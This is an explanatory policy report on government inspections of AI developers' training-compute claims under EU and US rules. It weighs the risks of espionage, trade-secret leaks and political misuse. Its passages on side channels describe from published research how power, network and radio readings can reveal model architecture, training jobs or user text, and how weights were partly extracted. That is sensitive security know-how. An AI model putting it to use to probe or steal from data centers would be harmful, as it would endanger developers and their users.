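# Risks that government compute inspections serve espionage, leaks or political ends

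## What is a compute inspection, and what do developers fear from it?

A compute inspection is a check by government officials of what a developer says about its compute, whether on paper, on site or by technical means. Compute means both the computing work that trains or runs an AI model and the chips that do that work. A developer is a company that trains large models, whether or not it owns the data center. These checks matter because several laws and bills use compute to decide which models need close supervision, and usually only the developer knows the figure first-hand. Developers fear that officials will collect much more information than they need to check that figure. They fear spying, leaks of trade secrets (information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect), and inspections aimed at companies the government dislikes.

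### Compute, FLOP and thresholds

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During a training run, thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, passing batches of text through the model and adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. This arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in the training run.

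A developer can estimate that total from its hardware or from the model's design, and the European Commission accepts either method, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they reached. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40 percent of top speed, perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second together and pass 10^25 FLOP after about 29 days. The design method uses the rule of thumb that training an ordinary language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for every token (a short fragment of text). By that rule, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

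Both of these invented examples are near a legal threshold. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and therefore "systemic risk". The Commission guidelines hosted by PPC Land (2025) use that phrase for risks that are specific to the most advanced models and can have a significant impact on the EU market. American texts tend to set the threshold ten times higher. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) gives 10^26 FLOP as the previous federal threshold and as the figure in both California's bill SB 1047 and the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026.

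According to De Mooy, compute appeals to lawmakers because they can measure it, a developer knows it before training starts, and it depends on expensive hardware. But it is a weak measure of danger. A developer can structure a project to stay under a compute threshold, better algorithms can produce the same ability with fewer operations, and work after the main training run can change what a model does while adding little to the count. De Mooy therefore treats the threshold as a screen that helps officials decide where to look. The European Commission can partly correct for these weaknesses by moving the threshold or by designating particular models on other grounds, such as their number of users.

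### Why the developer's own figure may need checking

In the EU, the developer estimates its own model's compute. It must notify the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, within two weeks of meeting the threshold, and it must keep records of how it made its estimate. WilmerHale gives the permitted error as 30 percent, so a model that took 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could appear in a compliant estimate as 0.98 × 10^25. That is below the threshold, so the developer would have no reason to notify the AI Office.

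What belongs in the total is also open to dispute. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work that raises a model's capability. These jobs may run months apart, on different clusters and under different teams, so a developer can undercount by mistake. It may also have a motive to undercount deliberately, since crossing the threshold brings extra duties.

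*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Officials have to establish that the computing a developer declared happened as described, and that the developer did no large-scale computing it failed to declare. Company documents can partly confirm a declared run, but they are close to useless for finding one that the company left out.

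The fairly modest case for some check is that, without reliable information about how developers trained their models, the AI Office cannot tell whether they meet their obligations (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes similar reasoning behind SB 53, California's law on advanced AI: companies hold most of the expertise, so they design and disclose their own risk practices, while public bodies gain the power to verify what they claim. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The claims they cover concern risks and safeguards, which are much broader than a FLOP count.

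### Forms of inspection

The mildest check is a letter asking for documents. Officials might request chip purchase records, cloud invoices, the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips, and the worksheet behind the estimate, to see whether the figures agree. Interviews go a step further, because staff who answer separately may contradict the documents or each other. Baker and colleagues rate interviews as relatively simple and well precedented, but of unclear effectiveness, because that depends on how well the people involved can lie.

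During a site visit, officials can count the chips and see how much power and cooling the building has, which sets a ceiling on the compute available there. They cannot tell from the visit how the developer used that compute, since the same chips could have trained one large model or ten small ones in a year. They would need continuous monitoring to find out. Baker and colleagues discuss devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that record power use, and security features inside the chips that log traces of their activity.

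The most demanding check is to repeat part of the computation. Inspectors take the code, the data and a saved intermediate state of the model, rerun part of the training on computers that both sides trust, and compare the result with what the developer recorded. If the results match, that part of the declared work was probably real. Inspectors can then compare the total declared work with the total implied by the power readings. Without special protections, repeating the computation gives inspectors access to the model, the data and the code, which developers guard most closely.

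Baker and colleagues expect interviews and whistleblower programs to offer some assurance with little preparation, but they think developers could probably circumvent the chip-based and sensor-based methods until much more research is done. Their RAND working paper, which has not been formally peer reviewed, concerns agreements between states about the use of thousands of chips over several months. Because of that setting, they also count national intelligence activities, including human, cyber and signals intelligence, as a layer of verification, which a developer might find alarming. Spying is one of the accepted ways to check a claim in arms control, so a developer that hears the word "verification" has some reason to ask whether the speaker means to include it.

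### What the European Union can demand

The Commission's basic tool is the request for documents. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, allows it to ask a developer for the documentation that the Act requires and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the Commission wants, the deadline, and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. This wording seems clearly to cover a compute estimate and its supporting records.

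If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks, it may evaluate the model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, but must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and may request access to the model through software interfaces or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 101, a developer that refuses access or gives misleading information faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

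Neither these articles nor the detailed rules for evaluations in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provide for entry to premises, but the evaluation rules allow extensive access without it. Access may extend to the model's weights (its parameters), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and may match every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This is sensible because a developer that can watch a test can adapt to it, but it also makes it harder for the developer to find out afterwards what officials looked at. The regulation also provides for sharing information in real time or close to it, by methods that the Commission defines, which is the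 closest these rules come to continuous monitoring.

Access to the model only partly helps officials check a FLOP figure. With the weights, they can count the parameters, which are one input to the design method. But the weights contain no comparable record of how many tokens the model was trained on, so officials would still depend on the developer's records for that number.

EU law does include a true power of entry, but it covers AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment to the Act available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, added Article 75a, which lets AI Office officials enter business premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if someone obstructs them. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives 2 August 2026 as the date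 these powers start to apply. They cover systems where the same company or group made both the product and the underlying model, with some exceptions, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Recital 31, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, treats the Commission's authority over models as a separate power under Article 88.

It is therefore unclear whether officials who enter an office because of a chatbot could also use the visit to check a claim about training compute. Article 75a allows them to use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the Act also includes duties on models, so evidence from the visit could plausibly support a case about a FLOP figure. Geography is a firmer limit, because the power covers only premises in the Union and not, for example, a training cluster in Texas.

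### What the United States can demand

No federal law appears to compel a domestic developer to accept a compute inspection. The best available evidence concerns access to models. De Mooy writes that review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary and that the government has no statutory authority to force companies to hand over their models unless it invokes the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Officials who cannot demand a model probably cannot demand entry to the data center where it was trained, though this is an inference from one kind of access to another. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule asking developers to report information, but the rule did not create a system of visits.

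The lack of a legal power may be little comfort to developers. De Mooy thinks laboratories go along with the current process because they probably calculate that resisting would be worse for them. A formal power at least comes with a stated purpose and a route of appeal, which officials who rely on informal pressure need not offer.

Physical checks are more familiar in export control. The US government restricts foreign sales of advanced chips, and *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the conditions that licenses carry. Some Middle Eastern buyers face security and reporting requirements. Recipients of certain chips bound for China must screen their own customers to keep barred parties from gaining remote access. Under official guidance, exporters should also check whether a customer's data center has the infrastructure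 to run the chips, with extra scrutiny for those of 10 megawatts or more. Companies do most of this checking themselves, but the Commerce Department can also conduct an end-use check, in which officials visit a foreign recipient before or after shipment to see whether the goods and their user match the paperwork.

Such a visit can establish who holds the chips and where, but not how many FLOP ran on them, and it does not cover developers that train domestically. The connection with intelligence work is explicit, however. Morgan Lewis notes that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for giving export-control officials better access to the intelligence community so they can develop leads. The plan, as the firm describes it, is for information to go from intelligence agencies to enforcement officials, whereas developers worry about enforcement officials passing information to intelligence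 agencies.

### Three fears, and why they attach to the state

Baker and colleagues favor verification but concede that without restraint it could compromise sensitive information and centralize information and power. Developers fear spying, leaks and political use, which differ in who would do the harm and how.

| Fear | Who acts | What they take | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | An intelligence service of the inspecting state, or an inspector working for one | Weights, code, customer data, knowledge of the site's defenses | The developer and its customers; its home country, if the inspectors are foreign |
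| Leaks | A careless or bribed official, an outside expert, or a thief who breaks into the agency's files | Trade secrets, such as training methods or the size of the next cluster | The developer, usually to a competitor's benefit |
| Political use | Ministers or officials who direct the inspecting agency or receive its findings | Possibly nothing secret: staff time, reputation, permission to sell | The targeted company, and others that keep quiet after watching |

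These cases differ in what the state intends. In spying, the state secretly collects information for a purpose it does not admit. In a leak, information gets out against the state's wishes. Political use can be open, as when a ministry passes findings to a favored national company or an agency repeatedly inspects one critic. The categories can overlap. If a foreign service hacks the inspecting agency, the foreign service is spying, but the inspecting state has suffered a leak, and the relevant remedy is better security at the agency.

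A private auditor could also leak, but the developer normally chooses its auditor, limits by contract what the auditor may see, and can sue or end the engagement if something goes wrong. A developer that refuses to answer a state inspector can be fined. The same government may also run intelligence services, subsidize domestic industry and buy AI products, and its officials may hold grudges, so more people have a use for what the inspector learns and more ways to ask for it. Developers therefore fear spying and political use mainly from the state, but they fear leaks from anyone who holds the information.

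The outside experts whom the Commission can appoint may come from private firms, but they work on the Commission's behalf and with its powers of access. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission must consider an expert's contracts with the developer, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months, and the expert must commit to confidentiality. The developer may submit reasoned concerns about an appointment but cannot veto it. The Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to keep adequate protections for business secrets, but the secrets may already have leaked by then.

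## What could an inspector learn about a developer's secrets?

To check one FLOP figure, an inspector has to look at the developer's internal records, most of which contain much more than that figure. A chip count or a power reading reveals fairly little by itself. Job logs and training code can reveal the developer's research program, and access to the weights exposes the product itself.

### What each record proves and what else it shows

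| Record | What it proves about the FLOP figure | What else it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | The most the developer could have computed | Suppliers, spending and, if it lists orders, the size of the next cluster |
| Job logs | How many chips worked on the declared run, and for how long | Failed runs, other projects, sometimes other customers |
| Power data | When the chips were busy, and roughly how busy | Whether they were training a model or serving users |
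| Network data | Which chips worked together, and how long each training step took | How the developer splits a model across chips |
| Training code | How many operations each step should take | The training method |
| Data volumes | The number of tokens, which the design method needs | The model's approximate size, in combination with the FLOP figure |
| Model weights | The number of parameters | Nearly everything a thief needs to run the model |

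A chip inventory is stronger evidence if it also covers the wiring, because chips need very fast links to train one large model together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that officials can better check a claim about training compute if they know how many chips share such links. The wiring would also show a rival how the developer builds its clusters. O'Gara and colleagues expect companies to worry about trade secrets and want rules on who may see such information and act on it.

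Job logs are probably the most useful record for the hardware method. They typically list each job, the chips it used, when it started and stopped, and whether it crashed. A few lines would be enough to count the chip-hours of the declared run, but inspectors need the rest of the log to check whether the developer left anything out. The rest covers abandoned runs, small experiments that came before the big run, and early work on the next model. A competitor could use it to learn which ideas the developer tried and dropped, without paying for the experiments.

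The EU's compute total includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, so officials may reasonably ask for a breakdown by stage. That breakdown shows how the developer divides its compute between the main training run and later refinement, a research decision that rivals would like to copy or avoid.

Sharing only part of the training code is even harder. An engineer can use the code to calculate the number of operations in each training step, or to rerun a step and compare the results. But the code also contains the model's architecture and the methods that make training stable and cheap, so an engineer who reads it for the calculation will learn those too.

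### Working out a model's size from its compute

A hypothetical example shows why a developer might object even to disclosing data volumes, which look like the most harmless item in the table because the disclosure may be only a single token count.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and the run reaches 40 percent of it, a share that engineers call utilization. The total is:

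50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.555 × 10^26 FLOP

This is about 1.6 × 10^26, which is above both the European and the usual American threshold. Now suppose the inspector also learns that the model trained on 30 trillion tokens. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, that gives:

parameters ≈ 1.555 × 10^26 ÷ (6 × 3 × 10^13) ≈ 860 billion

The inspector now has a fair estimate of the model's size, although neither record states it.

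The 6 in the rule is the approximate number of operations, or FLOP, that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind the research group's public database of AI models, uses this rule for ordinary language models.

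The estimate has several weaknesses:

- **Active parameters.** Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. The rule counts only those active parameters. If each token used one eighth of the model, the whole model would have about 6.9 trillion parameters.
- **Repeated data.** The rule needs the number of tokens the model processed. If the developer's 30 trillion tokens were the size of its dataset, and it went through the dataset twice, the answer would fall to about 430 billion.
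- **Utilization.** Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large training runs. That range alone allows anything from about 650 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters.
- **Lost time.** If crashes and side projects took up a sixth of the 90 days, the answer would be about 720 billion.
- **Uneven arithmetic.** Some parameters do very little arithmetic, while the work of relating tokens to each other grows with the length of the text. For the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count comes to about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP, whereas the rule gives about 9.5 × 10^18. Most of the gap comes from the tables that turn words into numbers, which are a smaller share of large models.

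An inspector with the developer's own records could remove most of this uncertainty. Even the rough range would interest a competitor, because the number of active parameters largely determines how much computing each answer takes. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, the model in the example needs about 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP to process each token. A competitor could combine that figure with the developer's public prices to make a reasonable guess at the developer's profit margin.

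### How harmless facts add up

The rule connects the number of parameters, the FLOP figure and the number of tokens, so anyone who knows two can estimate the third. An official who has counted the parameters in the weights and confirmed the FLOP figure can estimate the number of tokens, even if the developer refuses to disclose it.

Even if a developer withholds both the parameter count and the token count, an inspector may be able to work them out. Each training step processes one batch of text. Suppose a power or network record shows one step per second, and a configuration file from a different visit shows a batch size of 4 million tokens. Over 90 days the developer would complete about 7.8 million steps and process about 31 trillion tokens. Combined with the FLOP figure, this gives roughly 830 billion parameters. An official who had only the step time or only the batch size would see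 it as a routine engineering detail.

An inspector can also learn more by combining records collected over time. Two chip inventories taken a year apart show how fast the developer is expanding, and a list of pending orders suggests when it could start a larger training run. The agency's whole file on a developer can therefore be much more sensitive than any single document in it, and a confidentiality review that considers each document separately will tend to miss this.

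### What power and network measurements give away

Researchers have shown that an observer can infer what a machine is doing from its power and network readings, even though these contain no text or weights and so seem safer than code. Such indirect signals are called side channels. How much an observer learns depends heavily on the sensor's speed and its distance from the chip.

An inspector could easily recognize the general type of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a data-center AI chip. They recorded five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model for users) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not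 in its training examples. Training was recognizable mainly by the moment in each step when the chip updates the model's parameters.

Other methods reach similar results. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) gave his software recordings of only idle time and inference, and it still flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training. He tested one chip and a small model of 168 million parameters. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) looked for training across 152 workloads using the ordinary readings that chips report to their operator. Gargiulo and Kulp put that method's average accuracy at 98.2 percent.

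These methods need readings from individual chips. A meter on a whole building might take ten readings per second, about a million times fewer than Gargiulo and Kulp's probe. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They looked for a cycle that repeats about once a second during training, as chips draw more power to compute and less while they exchange results. This cycle varies with the model's size, the batch size, the hardware and the way work is divided across chips, so it offers a clue to all of these, but an observer would need other facts to separate their effects.

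That result comes from synthetic data, so it may not hold as well at a real site. But *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the engineering problems, describes real facilities whose power falls from nearly full use toward an idle level of 20 to 25 percent within seconds and recovers just as fast. An electricity supplier could plausibly notice these swings without an inspection, which weakens the case for treating a site's general type of work as a secret.

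Power data is less helpful for measuring the amount of computing that officials are trying to check. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips that, in the worst case, a power trace alone could not rule out hidden work larger than the machine's declared capacity.

Network data reveals much more about how a developer works. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, studied a commercial-scale training platform whose customers don't tell the operator how many machines each job uses or how they divide up a model. Without reading the data itself, the researchers recorded which chips exchanged data, when, how much and for how long. They grouped chips that communicated with each other into jobs. The sizes of the transfers let them distinguish chips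 that held different layers of a model from chips that held copies of the same layers, and the gaps between transfers showed when each training step ended.

With one minute of this data, Jiang and colleagues correctly identified every training job and its division of work in their tests, and they reconstructed the timing of the steps to within 0.3 percent. They knew which chips sat in which machine, which a visiting inspector might not, but they could not observe traffic that stayed inside a single machine. Still, this is the strongest evidence that a seemingly mundane record can expose an engineering secret, because the system has run on a real platform since October 2024 and recovers facts that customers chose to withhold.

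Inspections of sites that serve users could also expose what those users wrote. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers reconstructed users' text from the pattern of experts a mixture-of-experts model used. An inspector whose sensors captured that pattern might be able to do the same.

### Could a sensor steal the model?

An inspector might also learn about a model from the radio noise that chips emit. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) placed an antenna up to six meters from computers with consumer graphics chips and worked out the architecture of the models running on them, even through walls. They identified the layers with 97.6 percent accuracy and their settings with 94 percent. The equipment fits in a backpack, and their example of an attacker is someone posing as maintenance staff, a disguise an inspector would not need. But a consumer chip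 in an office is a much easier target than thousands of chips running together in a noisy data hall, and Xiao and colleagues did not try to recover the weights.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered weights from a two-layer image network on a small Nvidia chip. They held a probe right beside the exposed silicon and took 20 billion samples per second. They also found signs of leakage from a language model from one meter away, through glass, but describe that part as exploratory.

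Three members of that team later helped show that such attacks are far from copying a complete modern model. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who had noise-free measurements and sought only a copy about as accurate as the original. Copying an eight-layer image network took 5,000 recordings, and an 11-layer one took 20,000. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 recordings were not enough. With realistic noise, the attacker would need more than ten million recordings to extract even the first layer. Large language models are far bigger than these networks, so an inspector who leaves with a power trace almost certainly does not have the weights. The realistic loss is information about architecture and operations.

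### Commercial harm and security harm

Commercial harm happens when a rival uses a developer's information to compete. The rival can save research time by copying training methods, and money by not repeating failed experiments. It can use expansion plans to decide when to buy chips or launch a product, and customer names to choose sales targets. The developer loses some of its lead, but the public may lose little and could even gain from stronger competition.

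Information causes security harm when it helps someone break in, steal a model or sabotage a site, and the harm can extend well beyond the developer. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that draws on 21 experts, warns that attackers may tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power equipment before a data center installs them. A supplier list from a chip inventory would help such an attacker prepare. A network diagram would show the main and management networks through which a thief could move a model's weights out, and a site visit would show where the guards and doors are.

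Inspection equipment can itself give attackers access to a developer's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that their probe requires physical access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring by the regulator. An attacker could copy or compromise each added device, or bribe the people who maintain it.

Theft of model weights is mainly a security risk, though it would also be a commercial disaster. IAPS values the investment behind leading models' weights at hundreds of millions of dollars and notes that a thief could easily use them. It also considers weights easier to protect than most secrets, because nobody can memorize terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation. However, the 860-billion-parameter model in the example would take up about 1.7 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which would fit on a pocket-sized drive.

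An inspector who reads a developer's code can memorize algorithms and ideas, such as a training method, and a search at the door will not find them. Model weights are too large to memorize. A developer might therefore have good reason to resist a reading of its code more strongly than a supervised test of its weights, even though the weights are worth more.

### How much do outsiders already know?

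A developer's claim that its compute is secret is weaker if the public can already estimate it. Epoch AI publishes free data on more than 3,200 AI systems, including their training compute, parameters, dataset size, cost and hardware. It also tracks which models exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its researchers found estimates of training time for 38 models released after 2020.

Some of these estimates can be made from published figures. According to Jiang and colleagues, Meta's largest Llama 3 model used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for 54 days. At about 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40 percent utilization, that comes to roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that publishes such details can hardly claim that an inspector would reveal its total training compute.

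When a developer publishes almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate the model's compute from its scores on standard tests. It uses models whose compute it knows to fit a curve relating compute to the score on each test, then finds the compute that would explain the new model's results. The developer cannot prevent this without withdrawing its product. But the estimate can be wrong, since better data or algorithms also raise scores.

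Epoch AI intends the ranges around its estimates to contain the true value 90 percent of the time. It labels an estimate "confident" if it should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 31. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

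For the example of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a confident estimate would run from about 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26. That range is clearly above the European threshold, but it leaves the American one in doubt. A speculative estimate would run from 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^27, which settles neither question. If a rival combined that wider range with a training set of 30 trillion tokens to infer the model's size, the answer would be anywhere between 28 billion and 27 trillion parameters, too wide a range to be useful.

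The claim of secrecy is weak for developers that publish their hardware or model size, and fairly strong for those that do not. For the second group, the approximate scale of compute is public, but inferring parameters requires a precise figure, which is not. Officials could therefore often use outside estimates to decide which developers clearly exceed a threshold, and reserve intrusive checks for cases near it.

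Many of these facts lose their value quickly. O'Gara and colleagues report that the compute in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold per year. At that rate, the largest run of two years ago used about one sixteenth as much compute as today's largest, and a competitor could learn little from its total about what to build next. Expansion plans lose most of their value once the developer announces them or the buildings become visible from the air.

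Knowledge of failed experiments probably stays useful for longer, since companies rarely publish it and a rival can still use it to avoid repeating the experiments. Building layouts and access routes remain sensitive for as long as the site operates. The commercial value of weights falls when better models appear, but a stolen model keeps any dangerous abilities it has.

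## Have inspections been used to gather intelligence?

Weapons inspectors have openly used intelligence from governments to decide where to look. It is harder to establish that a government has used inspectors to collect intelligence for itself, because it would try to hide this. With AI inspections, outsiders can mostly examine only who receives the findings and what the rules let recipients do with them. Some of those rules are secret in the United States, where the intelligence chief now leads the White House task force on AI. That is a good reason to ask for firmer limits, but it does not show that anyone has spied on a developer.

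### Intelligence in weapons inspections

A country with a secret weapons program will leave it out of its declarations, so inspectors need another way to find it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has relied on information from its member states. Governments gave it satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. The IAEA also called for a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium production.

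In both cases the intelligence went to the inspectors. Inspected countries worry that inspectors will pass information on, which IAEA rules forbid. The agency's standard agreement with states obliges it to take every precaution to protect the commercial and industrial secrets it learns, and its staff face criminal penalties for leaks. An inspected country can complain if these rules are broken, but it may never find out, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

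Inspected countries have more to lose than trade secrets, because the layout of a building or the depth of an underground room would help someone plan a bombing. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Scher and colleagues trace Operation Desert Fox, a 1998 bombing campaign against Iraq, to Iraq's failure to comply with UNSCOM's inspections. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States followed nine days later.

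We cannot tell from the bombings alone whether inspection findings reached the planners. To prove that they did, an investigator would have to establish what the inspectors recorded, who received it and how the recipients used it. The same test should apply to accusations about AI inspections. A developer has reason to take precautions if an intelligence service can see its files and would benefit from them, but this does not prove misuse.

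### What Executive Order 14409 lets agencies see

De Mooy describes the group that designed the American review of AI models as led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend government networks. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) divides the work more evenly. The Treasury, the NSA's director (on behalf of the defense secretary) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA design the process together and consult White House and Commerce Department officials. But the NSA's director makes the most important decision, determining which models count as "covered frontier models" with a classified test of their hacking abilities.

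A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not define "access", which could mean only sending questions to the model to learn how it behaves, or receiving a copy of the weights that officials could run indefinitely.

The order doesn't mention training compute or visits to data centers, but officials could learn a good deal about compute from a review of a model's hacking abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The model's size and the amount of training data would be enough to estimate its training compute.

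The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The limits on use matter most for the fear of spying, because an agency can keep a model confidential and still use it for its own operations. However, the order leaves these limits to be defined in a separate framework. Its closing provisions also create no right that a developer could enforce against the government, so a developer would need to find one in a contract or another law.

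The White House's framework for testing AI models is secret. On 3 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials had met their deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, according to Fortune (2026), Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to review a draft. The White House had no plans to publish it and had not done so by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

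So some developers probably know what they are agreeing to, but their customers and the public cannot check whether the framework stops the NSA from keeping a model or using what it learns for unrelated work. The administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models, to stop publishing its assessments, which leaves outsiders with even less information.

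De Mooy accepts that officials should keep some of the testing secret. She points to export controls, where the government published simple thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, but classified its assessment methods. She would classify specific technical findings but publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, along with yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. This seems right, and the limits on use should be public too, since a hacker would gain very little from reading that the NSA must delete a model after 30 days.

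### Several jobs for the same agency

The NSA has other reasons to be interested in these models. Three days after the order, President Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI and national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models broadly available to agency staff. It also directs the defense and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to help companies secure their data centers, possibly through information sharing, joint testing and research, and technical support.

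The NSA may thus assess a developer's model, want to use that model, and advise on the defenses of the building that holds it. The government has announced all of this, and developers may badly want the help, since few could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service alone. But someone who advises on a network's defenses will learn how it is built and where it is weak. A purpose limitation, a rule that officials may use information only for the purpose they collected it for, would have to specify whether the NSA can use what it learns in one job for another. Without such a rule, a stated purpose of "national security" could cover all three jobs and much else.

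Foreign spies are also a danger. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. So a developer might trust every American official involved and still object to the government keeping these files.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the new Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The appointment puts the intelligence director in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology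 and economic policy (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026).

Clayton's career suggests a fairly ordinary explanation for his appointment as AI czar. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* lists his earlier posts as federal prosecutor in New York and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. In El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, Clayton compares AI to finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, says the task force focuses on how to use current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. But Clayton has also called AI a "national security issue" and has kept his intelligence post.

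It is unclear what the Super Intelligence Force may demand from companies. Trump's announcement did not indicate its authority or oversight duties, according to El Cronista. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Members discussed no new laws or rules at the 15 October meeting.

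Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The Force's leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate late notification. A useful breach report explains how the attacker got in and which defenses failed, so it could help an intelligence service protect other companies, or help someone repeat the attack. The report need not include a compute figure, but one about a stolen model might well describe the model and the cluster that held it.

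These reports could also reach other parts of the government. The Justice Department has formed its own task force, which includes members from the FBI and the department's National Security Division. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as the department's main contact with Clayton's group and says it coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI. A company's warning about a hack could plausibly reach a criminal investigator unless the reporting system's rules prevent it.

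Clayton's office connects him to the intelligence agencies, but it does not entitle them to a company's files or show that they have received any. Better evidence of spying would be an instruction to copy a company's report for an unrelated purpose, or an intelligence product containing details that could only have come from that report.

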